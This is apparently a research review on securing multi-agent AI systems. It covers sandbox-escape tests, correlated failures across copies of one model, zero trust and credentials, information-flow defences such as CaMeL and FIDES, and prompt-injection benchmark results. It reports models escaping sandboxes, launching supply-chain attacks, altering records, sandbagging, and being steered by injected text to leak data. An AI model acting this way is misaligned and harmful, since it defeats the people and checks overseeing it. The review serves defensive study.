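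A model can also reach outside a sandbox without using what it finds there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks and leaves something helpful outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that these models' rate of misusing what they found was only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

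Many of the attempts to reach outside the sandbox seem to come from unclear rules. These attempts fell by 68–96% when Anthropic described the sandbox in the model's instructions and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Such instructions are easy to add, but Anthropic warns that they can't replace fixing the sandbox. The scenarios were also designed to be tempting, so these rates don't predict how often an agent will leave a sandbox in everyday work.

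### When every copy fails at once

Suppose a company runs 20 Payers on the same model, each with its own $20,000 daily cap and a 1% chance of misbehaving on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%

and the chance that all 20 fail on the same day is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰, which the company can ignore.

If the failures instead share a cause, such as a flaw in the model that appears whenever the payment service changes its rules, the chance of any failure on a given day falls to 1%. But when a failure does happen, all 20 agents fail.

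If each failed Payer spends its full cap, the average loss is $4,000 a day in both cases. With independent failures, the company would have an incident roughly every five or six days, but would lose more than $40,000 on only about one day in a thousand. With a shared cause, it would have an incident roughly once every 100 days and lose $400,000 each time. Its record would therefore look better with a shared cause until the first incident.

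Real agents fall between these extremes. In the AISI replication, all 25 copies of Mythos 5 that started from the summary with 16 added statements continued the attack. In the 100 varied challenges, the same model tried to deliver malicious code 60% of the time. The two tests measured slightly different things, but they suggest that copies behave most alike when they face the same situation. Agents doing the same job in one company often face the same situation.

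Copies of an agent can attack the same target without communicating. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs attacked the same real company, and Anthropic found no coordination between them.

The worst case therefore has to cover every instance of a model, whatever its job. If all four agents in the invoice system use one model, the Reader could invent an invoice, the Matcher could approve it, the Payer could pay it and the Notifier could send a reassuring email to the supplier who should have been paid. The Matcher would no longer count as a check on the Reader, but the accountant and the cap still would, because neither depends on the model.

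### Does mixing models help?

Using different models for different agents should make the agents less likely to all fail together, but there is little evidence of how much it helps. In the AISI results, delivery rates ranged from 0% to 60%, so a second model might well refuse to go along with the first. But six of the eight models, from two competing companies, tried to deliver malicious code at least once. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also found that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, so changing supplier or upgrading doesn't reliably remove the problem.

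Järviniemi and colleagues tested the models one at a time, so their results don't show how often two models fail in the same situation. If Mythos 5 (which failed 60% of the challenges) and Astra (32%) failed independently, both would fail in about 19% of them. If Astra failed only where Mythos 5 also did, both would fail in 32%, and Mythos 5 would provide no protection against Astra. The separate rates fit either possibility. They also found that Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 often favoured the same invalid arguments, which suggests that mixing models from one company may achieve less than mixing models from different companies.

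Mixing models also helps only when both have to agree before anything happens, so it makes sense to use a different model for the Matcher, which checks the Reader's work. If either agent can cause the loss alone, a second model adds a second set of weaknesses. With the independent rates above, at least one of the two models would fail in about 73% of the challenges, compared with 60% for Mythos 5 alone. Splitting the 20 Payers between two models would make a simultaneous failure of all 20 less likely, but it wouldn't reduce the average loss unless the second model was more reliable.

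### The case against treating models as adversaries

Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an outside review of the model's system card, but disputes another part of Anthropic's risk assessment. If the rating is right, a company that designs its whole system around a hostile model is guarding against something that will probably not happen.

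In June 2026, a month before the AISI incident, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low". The incident shows that a model with this rating can still attack a stranger's software project. It doesn't prove the rating wrong, since it caused no known harm and the rating concerns much larger dangers. But a company worried about losing $20,000 needs a different kind of assurance from a company worried about catastrophes.

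People also disagree about whether developers would notice a model with coherent hostile goals. Anthropic argued in April that its assessment would probably have detected such goals in Mythos Preview. A post on Redwood Research's blog disputes that inference but considers the question less urgent for models at that level, because they seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

The incidents give only limited support to the strongest form of the assumption. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. AISI likewise suspects that Mythos 5 was mainly trying to complete its challenge. An earlier study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, though newer models have since replaced them. The possibility isn't purely theoretical, because Anthropic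 has published case studies of agents that altered records or hid a code change for their own motives. But an agent that will do almost anything to finish its task is reason enough to cap the payments it can make.

Treating models as adversaries also makes them less useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The company would have rejected that access a year earlier but now considers it routine because its developers get more done. Requiring a person to approve each action would reduce that benefit and may not add much safety. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that they became less attentive as the requests accumulated. Limiting what an agent can reach interrupts people less, so it is usually a better way to act on the assumption of compromise.

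A more basic objection is that permissions can't stop an agent from doing its permitted work badly. A coding agent that is allowed to change a program can introduce a subtle fault, and the Matcher can reject genuine invoices until suppliers stop delivering. In its August report, Anthropic assesses sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) separately from other threats. An agent can sandbag using only permitted actions, so blocking forbidden ones wouldn't prevent it.

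The company would need to check the quality of the work, for example with automated tests or by having a person redo a random sample. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice of checker because, if the model is misaligned, the copy may have the same reason to let the fault through. After an injection, however, a copy that hasn't seen the hostile text can judge the work fairly.

### Models as insiders

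Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He also thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, 2026).

Like a dishonest employee, a misaligned agent already has valid credentials and knowledge of how the company works, so a defence that looks for break-ins won't detect it. Companies can apply to agents the usual precautions against insiders, such as spending limits and rules that stop one person from both requesting and approving a payment.

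Precautions designed for employees work less well for AI agents when they rely on people being different from one another. Requiring two employees to approve a payment works because the second is unlikely to share the first one's motives, but two copies of a model might have exactly the same motives. Employees also have jobs and reputations to lose, while a company can't count on the prospect of punishment to restrain a model.

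Models are easier to investigate than employees in one respect. AISI could return Mythos 5 to the moment before its attack hundreds of times, changing what it knew and watching what it did, which no employer can do with a suspect. Models are harder to stop, though. Suspending a dishonest employee removes that person from the building, but stopping one agent leaves every other copy of the model at work, so the stop that Nadella asks for would have to reach all of them.

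## What does zero trust add, and where does it stop?

Zero trust adds a check to every request an agent makes, so a compromised agent can't use a resource just because it runs inside the company's network. The check establishes which agent sent the request and whether policy allows it, but not whether the agent has a good reason for making it. The check will therefore pass an agent that misuses its legitimate access or acts on a false message from another agent. Some designs narrow this gap by comparing each action with an independent rule or by tracking where the information behind it came from.

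### One request from start to finish

The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020. It describes zero trust as a way to make accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request on a network that may already contain an attacker. NIST compares older networks to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and then walk freely among the gates. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, which shrinks the area where everyone is trusted.

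NIST divides the checkpoint into three components. The policy engine approves or denies each request. The policy administrator carries out the decision, for example by issuing a credential for the session. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and blocks anything the administrator hasn't cleared.

Suppose the Payer in the invoice system wants to send a supplier $3,000:

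1. The Payer sends the request to a gateway in front of the payment service, with a signature made using a key that belongs only to the Payer.
2. The gateway passes the request to the policy engine, which verifies the signature and looks up the rules. It checks whether this agent may make payments, whether the supplier is on file, and whether $3,000 fits under the $20,000 cap.
3. The policy engine logs its decision. If it approves, the administrator tells the gateway to let this payment through.
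4. The payment service sends the money, and a separate log records the result.

NIST's model covers the identity check and allows policies based on the time, the state of the machine and recent behaviour. The company would add its own rules about suppliers and amounts.

NIST's zero trust guidance calls for granting access per session and allows the check on the requester to have happened "sometime recently". For AI agents, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call and a central policy decision on each request. This stricter rule makes sense because an agent can be compromised after the check, for example by reading a hostile email halfway through a session.

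The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. This protects the record, but it doesn't make misuse easy to spot. If the Payer pays a false invoice, the log will show a known agent making a permitted payment.

All these components become part of the trusted computing base. NIST warns that an administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules could make unapproved changes or accidentally disrupt the whole organisation. An agent with the same access would be at least as dangerous. The Five Eyes agencies say agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

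### Why the check sits outside the model

If the rule "never pay a supplier who isn't on file" exists only in the Payer's prompt, a hostile email can cause the Payer's model to break it. A gateway running ordinary code checks the supplier's name against a list and gives the same result however the email is worded.

In a benchmark for agents that access company data, Jarmak assigned certain files to a different user account on the same machine instead of relying on an instruction not to edit them. The operating system then blocked the agent's attempts to write to those files.

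The check also has to use data that the model can't write. If the Payer fills in a field saying that a purchase order exists and the gateway accepts it, the model is still making the decision, so the gateway has to look up the order itself. The Five Eyes agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, but hostile text in the task could mislead that agent too.

### Identities and credentials

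If all four agents in the invoice system shared one credential, anyone who compromised the Reader could make payments directly. If each agent has its own identity, an attacker who compromises the Reader can't directly use the other agents' permissions, and the company can cut off one agent without stopping the rest. The attacker can still do whatever the Reader's identity allows and use the Reader to influence the Matcher.

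The Five Eyes agencies go further and recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Attestation can reveal that someone has tampered with the program, but an agent misled by a prompt injection in an email, or one whose model is misaligned, will still pass because it is running the expected code.

Credentials that expire when a task ends give a thief less time to use them and prevent an agent from keeping permissions it no longer needs. Expiry gives less protection when the agent can do harm quickly. Without an overall cap, the Payer could empty a $1.2 million account in four minutes, before a five-minute credential expired. A credential valid for one named payment would limit the thief to that payment. But a compromised agent can request a new credential each time, so the service that issues them has to check every request against policy.

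A broker is a service that holds credentials and uses them on an agent's behalf. When the agent asks to read a file, the broker adds the key and forwards the request. The agent never sees the key, so it can't be tricked by hostile text into sending the key to an attacker, as Claude Code was. Project Navi, a company that responded to a NIST consultation, proposes a version for coding agents that puts the untrusted agent, the broker, and a privileged program called a runner in three separate containers.

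A broker prevents an agent from leaking a key but not from misusing it. If the broker forwards every request, a compromised agent can do almost as much as it could with the key itself. The broker also holds many keys, so a flaw in it could expose more than a flaw in any single agent.

### Messages between agents

Agents can sign their messages so the receiver can verify who sent them. The Five Eyes agencies recommend mutual authentication, in which both sides prove their identities before exchanging data. They also recommend checking that each message is recent and unaltered. An outsider then can't pose as the Matcher, change an amount on its way to the Payer or resend an old approval.

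Signatures barely reduce the Reader's indirect reach. If hidden text in an invoice leads the Reader to report a false amount, the Reader still signs the report, and the signature is valid. The Matcher can verify that the report came from the Reader, which makes the false amount look more credible.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Containers on one computer share the core of the host's operating system, whereas a virtual machine runs its own operating system. An agent in a container may be able to escape through a flaw in that shared core. An agent in a virtual machine usually has to find a flaw in the smaller layer of software that separates the machine from its host. Both kinds of sandbox are meant to keep an agent from reaching the host's files, its stored credentials and the other agents running on it.

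Isolating agents' files was enough to stop AgentWorm from spreading. But a sandbox doesn't limit which services an agent can use from inside it. In July, agents left OpenAI's sandboxes through a software repository they were allowed to use. OpenAI's redesign therefore combines virtual machines with separate network controls.

An outbound network limit is usually a list of permitted destinations, with a gateway that refuses all others. Such a limit could have blocked ChatGPT's Mac app from sending conversations to an attacker's server, which the app had no need to contact. NIST describes a similar arrangement inside a company's network, called micro-segmentation, which puts a gateway in front of each resource or small group of resources. An intruder who takes over one system has to pass a new check to reach the next.

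An agent can still misuse any service on its list of permitted services. The Notifier has to send email, so it could put confidential data in a message to a real supplier. A permitted service may also connect to other services or let several agents write to it, which extends the agent's reach without any change to the list.

### Separate identities for reading and writing

Many agents mostly read and only occasionally need to change something. Jarmak recommends a read-only identity for ordinary work and a separate one for each approved change. An agent investigating a failed software release could read the logs and settings but not change them. To return to an earlier version, the agent would name the service, the version and the expected effect. A person or a separate policy check would authorise that one operation, and the permission would expire after it ran.

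This stops the agent from directly making unapproved changes or deletions. It doesn't protect secrets, because an agent can repeat in its output anything it can read. Restricting what agents can read would help, but one organisation reported that agents made poor decisions because their narrow permissions left them with incomplete information.

The separation also has to cover indirect routes. An agent that can't delete a backup itself may still be able to take on an administrator's role, find a stored administrator token or ask a more powerful service to delete it. On some platforms, one permission covers both harmless and destructive requests. A company can then put a narrower service in front of the platform or require a person's approval for destructive actions. Jarmak's direct evidence for these practices is two practitioners' accounts, which show how such failures happen but not how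 often the practices prevent them.

### A valid identity and a bad decision

All these controls can work correctly while an agent does something harmful. *SoK*, the 2025 survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, calls this the trust-authorisation mismatch. Many systems check an agent's permissions once and then leave them fixed, although the agent becomes less trustworthy when it reads something hostile. For example, the same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or look for password-reset links.

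The confused deputy is an older form of the problem. The original, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, was a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write in a directory that also held billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The Five Eyes agencies give a modern version, in which a company's update agent has broad permission to change files on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and also clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider isn't in the IT group that has the authority to ask for that.

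The usual remedy is to check the requester's authority as well as the agent's. In the firewall case, the system would refuse the request because the insider isn't allowed to delete logs. This works when the system can identify who made the request. In the invoice system, the false information comes from a stranger with no account. By the time a payment request reaches the gateway, it comes from the Payer and follows a routine match. Narrowing authority each time one agent hands work to another can help, but only if each handover preserves the record of where the request began.

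In 2020, NIST noted that an attacker with valid credentials can still use whatever the account allows, and that someone might trick a software agent into doing a task for them. Zero trust makes it harder for such an attacker to move on to other systems, and the policy engine may deny access if it detects unusual activity. But a false invoice for an ordinary amount would involve little unusual activity to detect.

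### Can permissions follow trust?

*SoK* proposes permissions that change with the agent's trustworthiness. It compares trust with risk in a safety margin ratio:

safety margin ratio = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action

If the ratio is above an upper threshold, the action runs. If it is below a lower threshold, the system blocks the action, and anything in between goes to a person.

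Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 1.5, and a payment has a risk of 0.5. If the Payer works from the company's own records, it might score 0.9 for both kinds of trust. The ratio is then 0.81 ÷ 0.5 = 1.62, so the payment goes through. If the bank details came from a stranger's email, trust in the information might fall to 0.4. The ratio is then 0.36 ÷ 0.5 = 0.72, so the system blocks the payment.

These numbers are invented, and finding real ones is the hard part. If a model estimates the trust scores, hostile text might raise them. If ordinary code sets the scores based on the information's source, the formula is safer but does little more than a rule that bank details must come from company records.

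*SoK* also offers a proof that no program can tell, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever try to break a fixed set of permissions. Such a program could solve the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. The proof rules out perfectly predicting what an agent will attempt, but it doesn't support the survey's broader conclusion that fixed permissions fail for agents. A gateway can still block a forbidden payment when the request arrives, without having predicted it.

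### An experiment with a compromised Validator

In September 2026, Safin and colleagues tested how well a gateway works when an agent's judgement has already failed. Their system had a Supervisor that passed tasks along in a fixed order, a Researcher that retrieved documents, a Validator that approved or rejected actions, and an Executor that carried them out on a database of 1,000 email records. The researchers used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran each set-up three times.

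Before the Executor could act, the authorisation layer required a signed, single-use token valid for one task. It also consulted a policy oracle, a separate piece of code that determined, without relying on the Validator, whether the action was permitted.

The study tested two attacks. The first replaced the Validator with a program that forged an approval for every task. In the second, the Validator worked normally, but the Researcher retrieved a document falsely claiming that someone had already approved the task.

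| Attack | Authorisation | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks the Validator approved | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False claim in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False claim in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| False claim in a document | On, with an Observer | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

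Once the researchers switched on authorisation, no unsafe action ran, even though every approval was forged. This result is more informative than the Validator's 100% failure rate, which doesn't measure how easily a real model would fail because the researchers had replaced the Validator with a program that always approved.

A further test showed that the authorisation layer's protection came from its policy oracle. The attacker had the signing key and could make valid tokens. The token check alone worked no better than no protection, while the policy oracle alone blocked every unsafe action. Signatures can still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key, but the experiment didn't test that.

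The oracle's perfect score also needs careful interpretation. Its main policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to mark tasks as safe or unsafe, so it was bound to agree with them. The researchers repeated the test with a separate list of permitted actions and again found no unsafe actions, but they wrote that list too, and it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. A real company's policy will have gaps, and an oracle can't block a harmful action that its policy permits.

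The false claims in documents never got an unsafe task approved in the basic system, but they led the Validator to reject about half of the legitimate work. Authorisation can't fix this, because it can only block actions that the Validator has approved. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% probably reflects variation in the Validator's answers.

Safin and colleagues therefore added an Observer, another call to the same model, to remove false claims of approval before the Validator sees them. This cut the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), but the authorisation layer stopped all three.

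The experiment used one model and obviously false claims, so the Observer would probably do worse against a subtler attacker. The oracle's result should depend less on the attacker's skill, because the oracle never reads the retrieved documents.

### Signing, sanitising and limiting tools

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, ICML 2026 workshop) compared several defences on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. It tested 14 kinds of prompt injection 50 times each and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. All the agents already had warnings in their prompts.

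Message signing gave each message a signature and a record of its origin. Sanitisation checked the format and length of messages and used a small classifier to look for instructions hidden in data. Role-scoped tools limited each agent to the tools for its job. The fourth defence looked for unusual patterns of communication.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator |
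|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Role-scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing worked best against attacks through messages but did nothing against attacks through tool outputs, which reach an agent before it has signed anything. Sanitisation worked best against attacks through tool outputs, and no defence worked well against every kind of attack.

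The table counts successful attacks, not the damage each one did, so the weak percentages for role-scoped tools may understate how much they reduce the blast radius. With this defence, no agent managed to use another role's tools. The remaining attacks had to work through the agent's own tools or outputs, for example by corrupting a report.

Some of the results are hard to explain. Paul and Nandy say that signing works because an attacker can't forge a valid signature. That would stop an outsider's message, but several of their attacks start from a compromised agent, which would sign its own hostile messages. In Safin and colleagues' experiment, signatures gave no protection once the attacker had the key. The sanitiser also checked messages between agents, yet attacks through those messages still succeeded 31% of the time. The paper gives an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but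 the rates in the last row of its table average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all long out of date, and the attackers used a fixed set of attempts. The ranking of the defences is therefore more useful than the rates, but it also needs retesting on current models.

The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. False alarms may be a bigger drawback, because the sanitiser's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If each of the workflow's 15 messages independently had that chance of a false alarm, about 29% of workflows would have at least one.

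### Tracking where information came from

An identity check verifies who is making the current request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (January 2026) proposes SEAgent, a system that also checks what led to the request. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program and none can override it.

SEAgent labels each agent, tool and database by its security properties. It also records how information moves between them, including across several rounds of conversation, so its rules can cover the whole path the information takes. A rule might block a sensitive tool, or ask the user first, whenever the request can be traced back to an untrusted source. SEAgent can therefore catch a confused deputy that an ordinary permission check would miss.

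No attack succeeded against SEAgent in the paper's tests, which included confused deputy attacks and attacks through untrusted agents. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection. An earlier isolation system, IsolateGPT, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless activity in tasks that used several tools.

In the invoice system, a rule that nothing from a stranger's email may lead to a payment would stop the Reader from causing false payments. It would also stop every real payment, because genuine invoices arrive by email too. The company would have to make an exception for invoices that match its own records, so it would still need the purchase-order check from the worked example.

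SEAgent assumes that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to, and that the tools come from a trusted supplier. Its test results therefore don't extend to misaligned agents. SEAgent still stops an agent from using a blocked path, whatever the agent's motive. But if the Payer's own model decides to make a bad payment, there may be no untrusted source for SEAgent to trace, and the path will appear safe.

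### The Five Eyes recommendations and current practice

ASD's ACSC and its Five Eyes partners recommend most of the controls described here. They want each agent to have its own keys, every call between agents to require authentication, and credentials to expire when the job is done. They don't report how many organisations use these controls, and there appear to be no official adoption figures for AI agents.

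Individual cases, such as the credential that OpenAI's sandboxes shared and the OpenClaw configurations without isolation, suggest that practice lags behind the advice, but they can't show what a typical business does.

The standards are also unfinished. In 2020, NIST called the question of how software agents should prove their identity when they manage a zero trust system "an open issue". In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) took up agent identity more broadly in a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which shows wide interest but not adoption.

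The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now summarizes the responses and invites further comments with no fixed deadline. NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on the subject. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for building one.

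Companies can start before a standard is finished. The Five Eyes agencies advise them to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, and ordinary software has long used separate keys, expiring credentials and read-only accounts. Existing tools will probably work less well for agents that create sub-agents, because each sub-agent needs an identity and a suitable share of authority as soon as it starts work.

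## How can limits survive delegation and combined permissions?

Limits survive delegation if software outside the models passes them on with the work and keeps a record of what the agents have already done. Checking each permission separately misses cases where two permissions are harmless alone but harmful together, even when different agents hold them. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, deal with this by tracking where information came from. *Bounded Agents* instead narrows permissions and budgets at each handover and forbids certain combinations of actions. All three stop most attacks in tests, but agents complete fewer tasks under them and can still make bad choices that the rules allow.

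### Two safe permissions can make a leak

An agent that may read confidential files and send email can email those files to a stranger without exceeding either permission. An access check that evaluates each request separately would approve both steps. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on.

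Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the most dangerous combination of permissions: access to private data, exposure to content that strangers can influence, and the ability to communicate with the outside world (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). An agent with all three is open to data theft, and removing any one prevents it. Vendors that fixed such flaws usually blocked outside communication, but users can bring the problem back by connecting tools from different sources. Willison distrusts filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade".

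Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's version, so the rule covers a false payment as well as a leak. An agent can also switch properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate and doesn't get it back. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

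### Splitting the permissions between agents

In the invoice system, every agent seems to satisfy the Rule of Two. The Reader handles strangers' email and sees the company's inbox, but it can't pay anyone or write to outsiders. The Payer can use the company's account and send money, but it never opens an email. Together they have all three properties, and text passes from one to the other through the Matcher. An architect should therefore treat the Payer as handling untrustworthy input whenever its input derives from a stranger's email. Under Meta's rule, its payments would then need a person's approval or a reliable check, such as ordinary code that looks up the purchase order.

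Willison describes a successful 2025 demonstration of this kind of attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity, in which the main agent collected confidential data and a browser sub-agent sent it outside the system.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator directed two other agents, one that could read a database and one that could send messages. All three ran CaMeL, a defence meant to stop untrusted data from changing what an agent does. A user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction, and the messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague but also emailed the applicants' information to an outside address.

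### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides an agent's work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy.

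Suppose someone asks a CaMeL agent to pay the latest invoice a supplier emailed. The planning model writes a program before any model reads the email. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the supplier's name and the amount, looks up the bank details in the company's records, and pays. Hidden text in the email can make the quarantined model return a false amount, but it can't make the agent send the supplier list to a stranger, because the program has no such step. A policy could also refuse any payment whose bank details came from the email.

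CaMeL failed in the job-applicant test because the orchestrator put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treats requests like this as instructions from its user, so untrusted text became trusted by passing from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They had not enabled any data policies. A rule on who may receive applicants' details could have blocked the email, but the messaging agent would still have been following a plan based on untrusted text.

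They also prove that the problem exists in any system with an orchestrator, at least one sub-agent and a tool that returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool has a sub-agent, it can put the tool's output in an instruction to the sub-agent. Otherwise, the agent returns the output to its orchestrator, which can put it in the next instruction. In both cases, some user request lets untrusted data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can pass results on in this way, which is usually why a company connects them.

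The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keeps its record of origin and never reaches the receiving agent's planning model.

Multi-CaMeL applies only when each agent takes instructions from a single parent. It doesn't cover agents that share memory or write to one another directly, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It also inherits a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even when untrusted data determined which value the program chose.

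### How FIDES works

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), attaches labels to data instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. One label records who may read a piece of data, and another records whether its source is trusted. When an agent combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

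Two policies use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted information led to it, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Under the first policy, an agent that read one stranger's email would lose most of its abilities. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading it. If the planning model needs information from the text, it can query a quarantined model whose answer is restricted, for example to yes or no.

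In the invoice system, the Payer could ask which of eight open purchase orders an email refers to. The answer carries only three bits (2³ = 8), too few to hold a hidden instruction. The amount and bank details would come from the company's records. A false email could still lead the system to choose the wrong order, but it couldn't create a new supplier.

FIDES blocks direct flows of data but not every indirect clue. Someone who can see which tools an agent uses might still infer something about the secret that influenced its choice. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because blocking such clues would prevent too much ordinary work.

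### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack settings. In CaMeL's published results, reproduced in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), one of 963 attacks succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and none of 963 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the OpenAI model, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the setting. With Gemini, it completed about half of the tasks in three settings and 1.4% in travel.

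Tests published in 2026 show that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but they do not support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that its task performance is comparable to that of an undefended agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. *Kairos* (2026) reports that 0.2–0.4% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded and that it completed 37–41% of tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 37.5% of banking tasks when it enforced its policies, about half its rate without them.

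Some of this gap may come from how researchers set up CaMeL. The planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. Other failures come from the design itself, because an agent that has fixed its plan can't add a step when a tool returns something unexpected. Randori, a system tested in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also tracks data but completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

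To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran the benchmark with five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. With multi-CaMeL, none of 4,745 attempts succeeded. Two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%), account for most of the 12.9% average. With no defence, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL therefore had few successful attacks to prevent on the newer models in this test, although the benchmark's fixed attacks are easier to resist than a person who keeps adapting.

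The drop in task completion was also smaller with newer models. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drops were 13.4 points from CaMeL and a further 0.85 from multi-CaMeL.

In the FIDES tests, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o, and none succeeded once the policies were on. The basic agent was as secure as FIDES under the same policies, so the advantage of FIDES was that it finished more work under them.

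| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of its failures were by design, since some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

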